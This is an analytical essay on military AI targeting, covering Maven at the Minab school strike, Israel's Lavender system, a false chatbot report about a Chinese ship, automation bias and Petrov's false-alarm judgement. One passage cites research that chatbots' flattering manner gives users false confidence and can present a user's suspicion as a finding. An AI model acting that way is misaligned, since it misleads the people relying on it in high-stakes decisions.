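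Maven's role in the strike is disputed. Maven Smart System, Palantir's command-and-control platform, has Anthropic's model Claude built in and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. People familiar with the strike told The Washington Post (2026) that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list. But officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts. Erfan (2026) summarises Bloomberg's report, but the headline, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, goes further than the summary. Palantir has since changed Maven so that it reviews the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. The change suggests that such a review was missing, though it does not show that Maven proposed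 the school.

A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but that is the pace of the strikes, not the time spent on each target. Central Command had reviewed targets before the war, although it is unclear whether it used an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind them. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. A shortage of trained people would weaken checking with or without AI.

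Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Members of Congress asked whether a person had verified the target, and Military Times reported that they were still waiting for an official explanation. In July, Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reported a further demand for the findings. The same week, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had held off ordering the intelligence review that normally follows such a mistake.

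### Lavender and twenty seconds a name

Israeli officers allegedly approved targets in Gaza too quickly. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender, an AI system that rated how likely residents of Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, even though a sample check had found that about 10% of the names were wrong. Keating repeats the magazine's description of these officers as a "rubber stamp".

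The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's directives.

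The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A database that cross-references sources can also produce a ranked list of suspects, and officers can skip an independent examination that the rules require. The accounts do disagree about what officers did in practice. Records of which files the officers opened, and for how long, would settle that, but outsiders do not have them.

Speed would be tempting with a list of 37,000 names. One person could approve them all in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need 18,500 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work, at half an hour each. But extra time helps only if the officer has something to check. One of the errors that +972's sources described arose when a militant's phone passed to someone else. An officer who saw only a name and a recommendation could have spent half an hour on them, and confirmed that the target was a man,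 without discovering this.

### Separating the faults

People often cite these cases together as failures of military AI, but the evidence points to a different mixture of faults in each:

| Case | Bad data | Opaque reasoning | Hurried approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship | Not known, since the manifest is not public | Probable: the report's readers apparently did not know that a chatbot had identified the cargo | Probable: aircraft took off before anyone traced the claim |
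| Minab | Established by press accounts of the inquiry | No public evidence that it mattered | Alleged: officials passed over warnings about old intelligence |
| Lavender | Alleged: phones that had changed hands, for example | Alleged: officers did not have to examine why the system had marked a person | Alleged by the officers, denied by the military |

The two errors also have different remedies. Connecting the 2019 note to the target database could have protected the school at Minab, whatever software the planners used, but it would not have prevented the false ship report if the chatbot misread an accurate manifest. A label stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo might have led the first reader to stop the ship report, though a similar label at Minab would not have corrected the database entry.

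### Who follows the machine

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the largest experiment on this kind of judgement, published as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, described as coming from a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer.

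The people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in their own ability also affected whether they switched.

The participants were members of the public, and no one's life depended on their answers, so the result may not carry over to trained officers. If it does, a programme that gives chatbots to three million people at once will create many users with a little knowledge. Rismani and colleagues also found tentative evidence, in their small study of AI writing assistants, that a little knowledge can increase reliance.

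Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton in which people who used language models spent less and less time checking the results, and sometimes followed an answer they knew to be wrong. It also reports a Princeton paper's finding that chatbots' flattering manner gives users false confidence and keeps them within their existing biases. An analyst whose question reveals a suspicion of smuggling may therefore get an answer that presents the suspicion as a finding. Nobody has published the question asked in the ship case, so this is one of several possible explanations for the false report.

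On 16 September 2026, two days before CNN's story appeared, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their testimony is opinion, not measurement, but the ship is a good example of their concern. People presumably approved the plan, the flights and the preparations to board, and as far as anyone knows, none of them had seen what the claim was based on. The officials who stopped the operation had no better machine than the others, but they went back to the source of the claim while there was still time to halt the boarding.

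### Grave errors without AI

Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating, "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers." Such officers did not ask where their data came from or pass on their doubts. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the evidence.

A similar case happened in 1993, when the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was held up at sea for weeks until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none aboard. False intelligence about a Chinese cargo can therefore arise without AI. The 1993 dispute caused diplomatic anger but no fighting, which is a reason for some caution about the claim that the 2026 report almost started a war. But China had agreed to the 1993 inspection, whereas armed Americans arriving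 by surprise could have met resistance.

Agreement among human sources can mislead as well. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that an enemy was approaching, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos opposes letting machines decide whom to kill, but he thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

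Software might also have found the school in Minab. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that it could compare targets with public map services and refer anomalies to a person. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said in August that faster analysis lets his forces carry out missions that would have been impossible years ago (Defense One, 2026). A faster warning can save hostages or soldiers, though such successes often stay secret while failures leak.

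This reply is a strong argument against banning the tools outright, but it lacks a comparison of error rates with and without AI, which no military has published. Even if AI lowered the error rate, more false reports could reach commanders. Suppose analysts write 1,000 reports a month by hand, 2% are seriously wrong, and reviewers catch 95% of those. One false report a month then reaches a commander. Suppose AI lets the same staff write 5,000 reports and halves the error rate to 1%, but busier reviewers catch only 90% of the errors. Now five false reports get through. Commanders also receive about five times as many true ones, so the tradeoff may be worthwhile for routine matters. It looks much worse for reports that could lead to the boarding of another nuclear power's ship, where it would make sense to keep slow human checking.

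Shen Yi of Fudan University in Shanghai told Feng that China and the United States should agree on ways to stop technical failures from growing into security crises, which they could do without sharing military models or sensitive data. An agreed way to ask about suspect cargo would give commanders another source to check before boarding a ship, though they might not believe the answer.

### What made Petrov's doubt possible

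Keating suggests that people who call for a human in the loop are probably thinking of someone like Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983, Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre when a satellite warning system reported one American missile launch, and then four more. He correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warnings.

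Petrov did not know about the sunlight, and nothing in the system's output revealed it. In later interviews he gave other reasons for doubting the alert. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense to him. The warning system was new, and he did not fully trust it. The alert seemed suspiciously strong and clear. Soviet ground radar, which worked independently of the satellites, showed no missiles as the minutes passed. He had a good idea of when the computer might be wrong, even though he knew little about how it had reached its conclusion.

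The officers who read the ship report had few of these advantages. A vessel carrying nuclear components was a plausible threat during a war with Iran, so they had no reason to doubt the claim on its face. They could not distrust a new machine if they did not know one was involved. But they could have checked the report against independent evidence in the manifest and the intercepts, and they almost certainly had more time than Petrov, who had to decide within a missile's flight time of about half an hour.

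His example is a limited model for oversight. He admitted that he had never been certain the missiles weren't real, and people would remember him very differently if they had been. He also believed that the colleagues who might have been on duty that night, all professional soldiers trained to obey orders, would have reported an attack. If the ship report had included a note that a chatbot had identified the cargo, every reader would have had a reason to check, whoever was on duty.
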